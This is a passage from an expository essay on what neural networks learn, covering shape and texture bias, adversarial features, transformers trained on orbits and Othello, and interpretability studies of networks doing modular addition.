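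Geirhos and colleagues removed this regularity from the training data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on the repainted images, the patch-limited network reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The retrained ResNet-50 also gave the shape answer for 81% of the conflict images, up from 22%. The architecture was the same, so the difference must have come from the training data. Training on repainted images and testing on ordinary photographs gave 82.6% accuracy, while training on ordinary photographs and testing on repainted images gave only 16.4%, which makes sense because shape predicts the class in both collections and texture only in the ordinary photographs.

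### What a conflict between cues measures

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture in these images covers the background as well as the object, so a network receives much more evidence for the texture than for the shape. It may therefore follow the texture even if it relies more on shape in ordinary photographs. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection, because removing the texture from the background changed the same networks' shape-bias scores. The human scores may be too high, because people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines.

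Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts. With newer training methods, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid.

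The ranking of cues is less certain than the gap between people and the basic network, which is large and was measured on the same images. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing of this kind leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen further after shuffling partly because shuffling removes more of the cue it targets.

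They also found that networks trained on medical images rely more on colour, while networks trained on satellite and aerial images rely more on texture. Again, the cue a network relies on seems to depend on which regularities predict the labels in its training data.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape bias score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* because it ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet class for the conflict images, they gave the shape answer 4% of the time and the texture answer 21% of the time, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

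Kim and colleagues' new test measures how highly a network ranks the correct class when an image contains only one clean cue. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images but 0.49, almost exactly even, on the new ones. On the new images, larger models such as OpenCLIP, which is trained on captioned images, and DINOv2 showed a significant preference for shape at every size tested. The old images gave no clear result for two of the three OpenCLIP models.

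The new test measures something slightly different, though, because a network that can use either cue alone may still follow texture whenever both are present. The test also takes its shapes from classes such as hourglasses and its textures from classes such as strawberries, so the two halves of the score are measured on different objects.

Other recent work also finds more use of shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model the images themselves as well as or instead of their labels, rely much more on shape than traditional CNNs do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gets a similar result by imitating the development of human vision during training. The texture bias of machine vision found in 2018 was therefore not permanent. Cue conflicts can still expose weaknesses in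 newer systems. *CueClash* (2026) applies them to frontier vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and concludes that these models judge three-dimensional relations "close to the picture plane". This suggests that the layout of the flat image strongly influences their answers.

### A training set with the wrong labels

People can see both shape and texture, but a network may also use features that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a photograph of a panda that researchers altered too slightly for anyone to notice. A network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such images are called adversarial examples.

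An adversarial example designed to fool one network often fools others too, and even gets the same wrong label from them. Many researchers at first thought that these examples exploited noise that a network had happened to memorise, but that wouldn't explain why other networks make the same mistake.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by building a training set out of adversarial examples. One could, for instance, slightly alter the pixels in a photograph of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the picture would still show a dog and the label would look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks only on such pictures, then tested them on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels. Buckner reports that the new networks generalised well to the ordinary photographs.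 If the alterations had been mere noise, the networks should have learned nothing useful.

An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose a faint pattern in the pixels indicates the right animal in 80% of ordinary photographs. In the altered training set, the pattern always matches the recorded label, while the visible animal matches it only by chance. A network trained on this set can learn only from the pattern, so it will be right about 80% of the time on ordinary photographs, even though most of its training labels looked wrong. Here the cues conflict during training and agree during the test, the reverse of the experiment with the cats and elephants.

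Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them. When they removed these features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Together, these results are good evidence that networks normally get some of their accuracy from non-robust features.

The features may not always be completely foreign to people. Buckner also describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people nonsense images that networks classify with confidence and asked them to guess the network's label. People did better than chance for most of the images.

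### Real features and artefacts

Even if these features are not noise, Buckner argues that they could be artefacts, produced partly by the way data are recorded or processed, rather than real properties of dogs and cats. A viewer can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light source is and how strong it is, but the flare's shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like it. Buckner also gives the example of having a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spread across the field of vision, when sunlight flickered through the trees in a particular forest. The aura was a reliable sign of cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

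A feature can be invisible to people without being an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may contain contrasts that matter to a potential mate. What counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. For example, a director who deliberately adds lens flares to a film would not call them artefacts.

Buckner suggests three ways of telling the difference: finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether very different methods detect the same feature, and testing whether changing the feature changes anything else. For example, if someone with a migraine sees an aura while looking at a forest, medicine removes the aura but leaves the forest unchanged. None of these tests is decisive. Networks with different designs may share an artefact if all their training photographs came from similar cameras. A barometer reading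 is a good guide to storms, but it would fail the third test because changing the reading doesn't change the weather. Buckner accepts that requiring a feature to have causal power may be too strict for some sciences.

Whether a feature is an artefact matters less for explaining a network's success than Buckner's examples suggest. As long as the lens stays the same, the correlation between flares and light sources is lawlike, and a network can exploit it. The distinction matters when we want to know where the correlation will stop holding, because a new camera will remove an artefact of the lens but not a property of the plumage.

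### Features without a human concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers networks that succeed by using features that generalise well but for which no human has a concept. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from the people around it. A network with a "Clever Hans problem", by contrast, relies on subtle features that don't generalise beyond its training and test data.

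Boge describes concepts as fairly stable representations that their owner can combine in different ways and revise with experience. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat might have a concept of a hunting partner and a concept of a threat. Boge thinks networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. These are parts of a network that give it abilities like those that concepts give people, but they fail in ways that show they are not concepts.

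AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, is the clearest example of this worry. In a 2020 competition, about two-thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements, but biologists did not gain an equally good account of how a protein's sequence determines its shape. Writing about AlphaFold2's predecessor, Buckner speculates that such networks may use "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread across a whole protein.

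A network whose success people cannot explain may combine a great many familiar regularities rather than rely on a single feature they have no name for. This could be true of AlphaFold2, since Boge notes that nearly everything behind its success corresponds to well-known methods. People can also develop concepts for features they cannot perceive, as they did for ultraviolet light, which they detect with instruments. Until they do this for a network's features, though, nobody can deliberately build a case in which such a feature conflicts with a rival. The wrong-label experiment partly avoids this difficulty, because a trained network finds the features and the researchers do not have to describe them.

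### A network trained on planetary orbits

Sometimes people understand both regularities perfectly well. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Someone who wants to predict a planet's next position can continue its ellipse or calculate the force on it. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make G times the mass of its sun equal to 1. It starts at (1, 0) and is at (0.9801, 0.1987) after 0.2 units of time. Continuing the circle for another 0.2 units puts it at (0.9211, 0.3894). To use the force instead, double the latest position, subtract the one before, and subtract the acceleration towards the sun times the square of the time step:

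2 × 0.9801 − 1 − 0.04 × 0.9801 = 0.9210

2 × 0.1987 − 0 − 0.04 × 0.1987 = 0.3895

The two predictions differ by about 0.0001, so accurate predictions don't reveal which method produced them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from predicting that each planet stays where it is.

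To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers tested its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when it has few examples. They first propose what the state of the world consists of, which for orbits is relative positions, relative velocities and masses. They then invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state, train a copy of the network briefly on each task, and look at its answers for new inputs. If the network has learned to organise its inputs by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same answer on every task, and inputs with different states should often get different answers.

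A simpler case in the same paper uses a walker on a line of five places. Starting from the left end, the moves "right" and "right, left, right" both lead to the second place. For each task, the researchers label every place 0 or 1 at random, so a network that keeps track of the walker should give the same answer for both sequences. A transformer scored only 0.48 for treating such sequences alike, on a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), although it had always chosen legal moves. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78.

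Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each for orbits. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. They then trained it to predict forces. Given the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

After training it on forces in thousands of other systems, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for formulas, to summarise its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they did the same with a simple model that received the true state as input, they got Newton's law every time.

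This last comparison is not quite fair, because the simple model received each planet's mass directly. A planet's path around a much heavier sun contains almost no information about that mass, which cancels out of the planet's acceleration, F/m₂ = G · m₁/r². But this does not explain all of the failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which leaves only distance to determine their size, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got another wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

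### The law and what follows from it

How Vafa and colleagues made their data helps explain the result. They left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path from Kepler's equation, so every planet followed an exact ellipse around its sun. Training rewarded accurate positions, which a network could predict without calculating a force.

Newton's law still helps explain the network's success. Gravity keeps the planets in ellipses, which makes the regularity stable, and if the force fell with the cube of the distance, a network that relied on ellipses would start to fail. The network's strategy explains how it exploits that regularity. The experiments count against the claim that the network calculates with the law, or at least that it readily applies the law to new tasks. They do not show that it fits ellipses instead, or that its activations contain no information about forces.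 Vafa adds in *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an article from MIT, that the study tested whether models had so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

Vafa and colleagues also tried three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The training data certainly included text about Newton's law, but that was not enough for the models to recognise when to use it.

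### Networks that did recover the law or the state

Lemos and colleagues (2023), whom Vafa and colleagues cite, had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to get the same result with fewer assumptions. They attributed part of the earlier failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented positions to the transformer. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector, so before training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more similar than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of the coordinates from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. This imprecision makes it hard for the network to work out distances, which it needs to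 calculate the force.

Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it could use, and trained linear probes to read different quantities off its activations:

| Past positions available | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
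|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. The short history seems to have led the other network to use forces, although it didn't need them. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so two positions were enough to work out the whole ellipse.

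This is a substantive reply to Vafa and colleagues because it shows that a transformer can develop an accurate internal record of force by learning to predict positions. But it falls short of discovering gravitation. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more, and they knew to probe for force. Because the suns were all alike, the probe couldn't test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. Showing that the network uses its record of force would require an intervention.

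The evidence about Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs, is similarly mixed. Vafa and colleagues' transformer nearly always proposed legal moves, but on new tasks it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves. That would suit a network trained to predict the next move. But learning to predict moves also raised the transformer's accuracy at a new task, identifying which colour had more discs, from 75% to 96%. It must have learned a good deal about the board, and other researchers have used probes to recover the board from the activations of Othello networks.

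Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested systems designed to learn how their surroundings work. These systems turn observations into an internal vector z and learn to predict how it will change after each action. To check the predictions, the researchers ran them forward for H steps and compared the result ẑ with the vector that the system derived from what had actually happened:

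LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

In simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two systems that learn from rewards, could do well from camera images even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with its internal predictions alone. On the pendulum and cart tasks, the versions trained on images then earned much less reward. The versions that received positions and velocities directly, and whose predictions were accurate, did as well as the complete system. The image-based systems had particular trouble with velocity, which a single image does not show.

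### Regularities that never come apart

Collecting more test cases in the orbital data would not have shown which rule the network followed. If two rules give the same output for every input in a test, networks that follow either one will get the same score, however large the test is. For a lone planet on an undisturbed orbit, continuing the ellipse and calculating the force give the same output, apart from small arithmetic errors.

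A collision would distinguish the two rules. If an asteroid knocked the planet off course, calculating from its last two positions and the force would give a new orbit, while fitting an ellipse to all its earlier positions would give the old one. But a network trained only on undisturbed orbits might fail after a collision whichever rule it normally follows, because the input is unlike its training data. Geirhos and colleagues faced the same problem with silhouettes. The network might also use both rules and switch between them when they disagree, in which case its prediction after a collision would not show how it predicts the rest of the time.

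If the network only ever receives undisturbed orbits, it will succeed equally well under either rule. Finding out which rule it follows will then require looking at its weights and activations.

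## Recovering a network's algorithm: modular addition

Researchers who try to recover a network's method from its weights and activations have often started with modular addition, a much simpler task than predicting orbits. The input is a pair of whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and the correct output is (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Clocks add this way with p = 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

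The correct function is known, a computer can try all p² inputs, and a researcher can look at every weight in a small network. Only the network's method is unknown. The network could store a table of all the answers or use the structure of addition.

### Adding on a circle

One algorithm treats numbers as positions on a circle. It gives the number a the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. Write w for 2πk/p. The algorithm has four steps:

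1. Turn a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
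4. Do the same for a few other frequencies and add up the scores.

The final score is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Wrapping round needs no step of its own, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and the number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78. The point with these values is at 51.4°, a seventh of a turn, which is the position of the number 1.

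| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. If the network converts these scores into probabilities in the usual way, the right answer gets 31% with frequency 1 alone and 59% with both frequencies. Larger weights would also widen the margin, but training often includes weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero.

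The second frequency helps because it rearranges the numbers. The neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 on the first circle but 4 and 5 on the second, so only the right answer scores well on both.

### A transformer trained on 113 numbers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered this algorithm from a transformer with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer of 512 units. They set p to 113, trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The input was an arbitrary symbol for each of the two numbers, followed by an equals sign, and nothing in the design referred to circles or cosines.

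A Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies, gave the first clue. In the vectors for the 113 numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong. Later parts of the network used five of these six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues then worked backwards from the output. The weights that turn the units' activations into scores were almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. If the network follows the algorithm, the activations that these weights pick out should match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in those activations. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in step 4, explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

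Altering the network led to the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Part of the network remains unexplained. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 units well, and replacing their activations with the formula's values hardly changed the loss, but that test did not alter the other 79 units.

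At this size, a single frequency would work poorly. With frequency 1 alone, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, while the right answer would score 1. With the network's five frequencies, equally weighted, the same wrong answer scores about −2 and the right answer scores 5.

### Sudden late generalisation

The network did not use this algorithm from the start. It soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation "grokking".

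Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five final frequencies in its scores, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network got better at its training pairs without using the five frequencies, so it was memorising. Between then and about pass 9,400, its results on those pairs came to depend on the five frequencies, but its accuracy on the other pairs barely changed. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm's scores.

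The algorithm had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before test accuracy rose. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, these networks did not grok. With enough training pairs, the network improved on training and test pairs at the same time.

The timing of these stages can differ between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with no attention layer and p = 23. In this network, the frequencies were already growing during memorisation. Test loss then fell sharply while the weights as a whole were still growing, whereas in the 2023 transformer the weights had been shrinking for thousands of passes by the time test loss fell sharply. The simpler network first memorised pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on training pairs that appeared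 in only one order dropped to zero before it memorised those too.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Step 2 multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies vectors by weightings that depend on the vectors. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always weighted both inputs equally. Both answered every sum correctly, but the paper concludes that they used different algorithms. It calls the one described above the Clock and the other the Pizza.

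The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of a and b. In the worked example, the average of the points for 3 and 5 lies inside the circle in the direction 205.7°, half the total angle of 411.4°. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, some on each side of the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle.

To get from the average to the answer, the network has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two units are enough to produce an absolute value, as in the toy network that computed the distance between x and y. The resulting score for one frequency is

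|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For 3 and 5 with frequency 1, it is 0.62. With the same frequency, 0 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average lies near the centre, where the slices are thin, and the factor is only 0.22. With frequency 2, the factor for 0 and 3 is 0.90. Extra frequencies therefore also help the Pizza algorithm because each gives a large factor for some pairs where another gives a small one.

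In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer clearly depended on the difference between a and b, which it should not do in the Clock. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. Its accuracy fell to 33%, with failures on pairs that had particular differences, but keeping three circles raised it to 91%. Another test compared the effects on the scores of making the same small change to the vector for a and to the vector for b. These effects should match in the Pizza but generally not in the Clock. Their similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the ordinary one.

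Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with a mixture of the two kinds of attention. Mostly constant attention led to Pizzas and mostly learned attention led to Clocks, though wider networks needed more learned attention to produce a Clock. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers had vectors arranged in clean circles. In others, the numbers lay along lines or curves in three dimensions, and they left those cases for later study.

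### How units that only add can multiply

A network without attention has to get its multiplication from somewhere else. He and colleagues explain how ordinary units provide it. Each unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, with the same frequency and the same starting angle φ. For the mathematics, they suppose that the unit then squares the sum. Since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v², squaring yields the product that step 2 needs. Apart from a constant, the unit adds this much to the score of answer c:

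cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the square brackets is useful. The other two depend on φ and cancel when a network adds up units with well-spread starting angles. Three units at 0°, 60° and 120° would be enough. The trained network had 512 units, which covered all 11 possible frequencies with starting angles spread almost evenly round the circle.

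The factor in front is the square of the Pizza's, and it leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b even when every frequency is present. In the worked example, summing the useful term times its factor over all three frequencies gives the right answer a score of 1.25. The answers 6 and 3, which are twice 3 and twice 5 modulo 7, each get 0.375, and all the others get −0.5.

Real units replace negative sums with zero instead of squaring them. But when He and colleagues swapped that function for x² or |x| in a trained network, it still got every sum right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of guessing. The network therefore depends on the part of the function that treats x and −x alike. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for the unmodified function with random starting angles and matching output waves, the chance of a correct answer approaches certainty as the number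 of units grows.

He and colleagues also analysed why each unit ends up with a single frequency. If the initial weights are small, all the frequencies in a unit grow separately. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if the starting angle of its output wave is already close to 2φ. The fastest-growing frequency's lead compounds until it dominates the unit. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training can leave a single unit with a mixture of frequencies, so training does not force a unit to keep only one. This result does not imply that the waves are absent.

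### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two earlier ones, and studied all the units with the same frequency as a group. If each unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and the two waves start at the same angle, the sums entering these units trace out a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the starting angles are unrelated, the sums trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither shape is the circle that the Clock requires at this stage.

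Networks with learned attention mostly produced the disc. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock also produced it. This is good evidence that attention does much less of the multiplication than it would in the Clock.

This is weaker evidence that both designs follow exactly the same steps. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier test of how changing a and b affects the network, the two designs still differed strongly on average, although the test could not classify every network. Some units in networks with learned attention also received a wave in a + b, which in a pure Pizza appears only after the units have acted. The two designs seem to differ in degree, and Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that some networks were hybrids.

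### Networks that combine shuffles

A similar disagreement arose over other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where each element has one that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, their order matters.

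Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks trained to combine elements of a group learn to represent the elements by matrices and multiply them. Multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations of a circle, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case of this method.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every unit's activation depended on which of several sets, called cosets, a shuffle belonged to. One such set contains all shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5. They found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of single numbers that record whether a shuffle is odd or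 even.

A unit can test whether two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place m, and the second moves a card from place n to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 only if m and n are equal. The weights give the five possible values of m the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and give the values of n the same numbers with opposite signs, so the unit's sum is zero exactly when m and n match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

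A single unit does this imperfectly because it also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so it needs a partner with the signs reversed. If this account is right, the network should improve when every unit outputs the absolute value of its sum instead, even though it was never trained that way. The average loss did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Stander and colleagues also explained why the rival account had seemed right. Activations that depend on these cosets correlate with the matrix representations, so the scores resemble those of a network that multiplies matrices.

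Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the networks contained small sets of vectors that both sides had missed. For shuffles of five cards, one such set is five evenly spaced directions in four dimensions. Multiplying the vectors in a set by a matrix from the representation only rearranges them. The representation is therefore involved, as Chughtai and colleagues had thought, but the network can work with a list of which vector goes where, which is the kind of information that cosets carry.

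Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights, three times as fast as trying every input. They could get no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations, so theirs is clearly more complete. But the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how networks learn a generalised form of modular addition. It reports the same patterns that He and colleagues found for ordinary modular addition: each unit settles on one frequency, its output angle equals the sum of its input angles, and the units spread out over the frequencies and angles.

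### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a single account of both the Clock and the Pizza. Their account starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large problem in modular arithmetic into smaller ones.

For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so one can find (50 + 51) mod 91 using remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Dividing 50 and 51 by 7 leaves 1 and 2, which sum to 3. Dividing them by 13 leaves 11 and 12, which sum to 23, or 10 after wrapping round. The answer is therefore in both the set 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the set 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 is in both. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a single answer whenever the smaller numbers have no common factor. Each set is a coset, so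 this method intersects cosets, much as the networks trained on shuffles do.

A prime number such as 59 or 113 cannot be split up like this, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. If p = 66, the wave of a unit with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the unit responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and the rest of that coset. If p = 67, the frequency no longer divides p, but numbers six apart are still only 1/67 of a turn apart on the unit's circle. The unit responds almost identically to 0 and 6, and a little less similarly to 0 and 12. An approximate coset is a run of such neighbours.

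The construction starts with a few frequencies chosen at random. Each frequency gets units with different starting angles, so that they pick out the different approximate cosets that could contain the answer. The scores are then added up. The worked example with p = 7 has this form. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 gives positive scores to 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 is in both sets.

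McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If each frequency contributes a cosine of equal weight, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other answer by more than δm, provided that the number of frequencies, m, satisfies

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough when p is 113, for even odds (ρ = 0.5) and a margin of a tenth of the highest possible score (δ = 0.1). Squaring p, to 12,769, only doubles the number to eight, because the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. The Chinese remainder theorem likewise requires at most a logarithmic number of smaller problems.

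The evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. As p grew, the number of frequencies in the trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, whether or not p was prime. Replacing the units' inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. Networks with a single layer of units and no trainable vectors for the numbers are an exception to the logarithmic growth. They learn every available frequency, about p/2 of them, as the network of He and colleagues did. Adding another layer or trainable vectors reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

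These results strongly support the claim that the units respond as waves. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, any unit that responds as a wave is active on an approximate coset. Finding waves in a network with prime p is therefore not separate evidence for approximate cosets. Their results for p = 66 are better evidence, because some frequencies produce exact cosets and others don't, and every design favoured frequencies that do. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the account extends to all groups. For shuffles they rely on the work of Stander and colleagues, and they did not test the many groups in between.

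### An algorithm at the computational level

McCracken and colleagues call their procedure a "universal abstract algorithm". But in an appendix, where they use Marr's levels to explain why earlier researchers had disagreed, they place it at the computational level, which seems to conflict with calling it an algorithm.

All the successful networks compute (a + b) mod p, but so would a network that had memorised the whole table. Describing the networks by the approximate remainder procedure rules out memorisation, because the procedure specifies intermediate results (which approximate cosets contain the answer) and a way to combine them. A description that distinguishes between two ways of computing the same function belongs to the algorithmic level, however many networks it fits.

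McCracken and colleagues' analogy supports this. They compare their procedure to breadth-first search, which explores a set of linked points by visiting all the neighbours of one point before moving further out. Programmers can store the points in different ways and still be using breadth-first search. But a program that followed each path to its end before trying the next would be using a different algorithm, even if it visited the same points.

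One part of the account belongs to the computational level. As a matter of arithmetic, a few differently arranged approximate cosets can have just one possible answer in common, whether or not any network uses this fact. This explains why computing cosines suits the task of adding, just as Marr's shopping rules explain why a cash register should add. The account as a whole therefore describes a strategy, which spans both levels.

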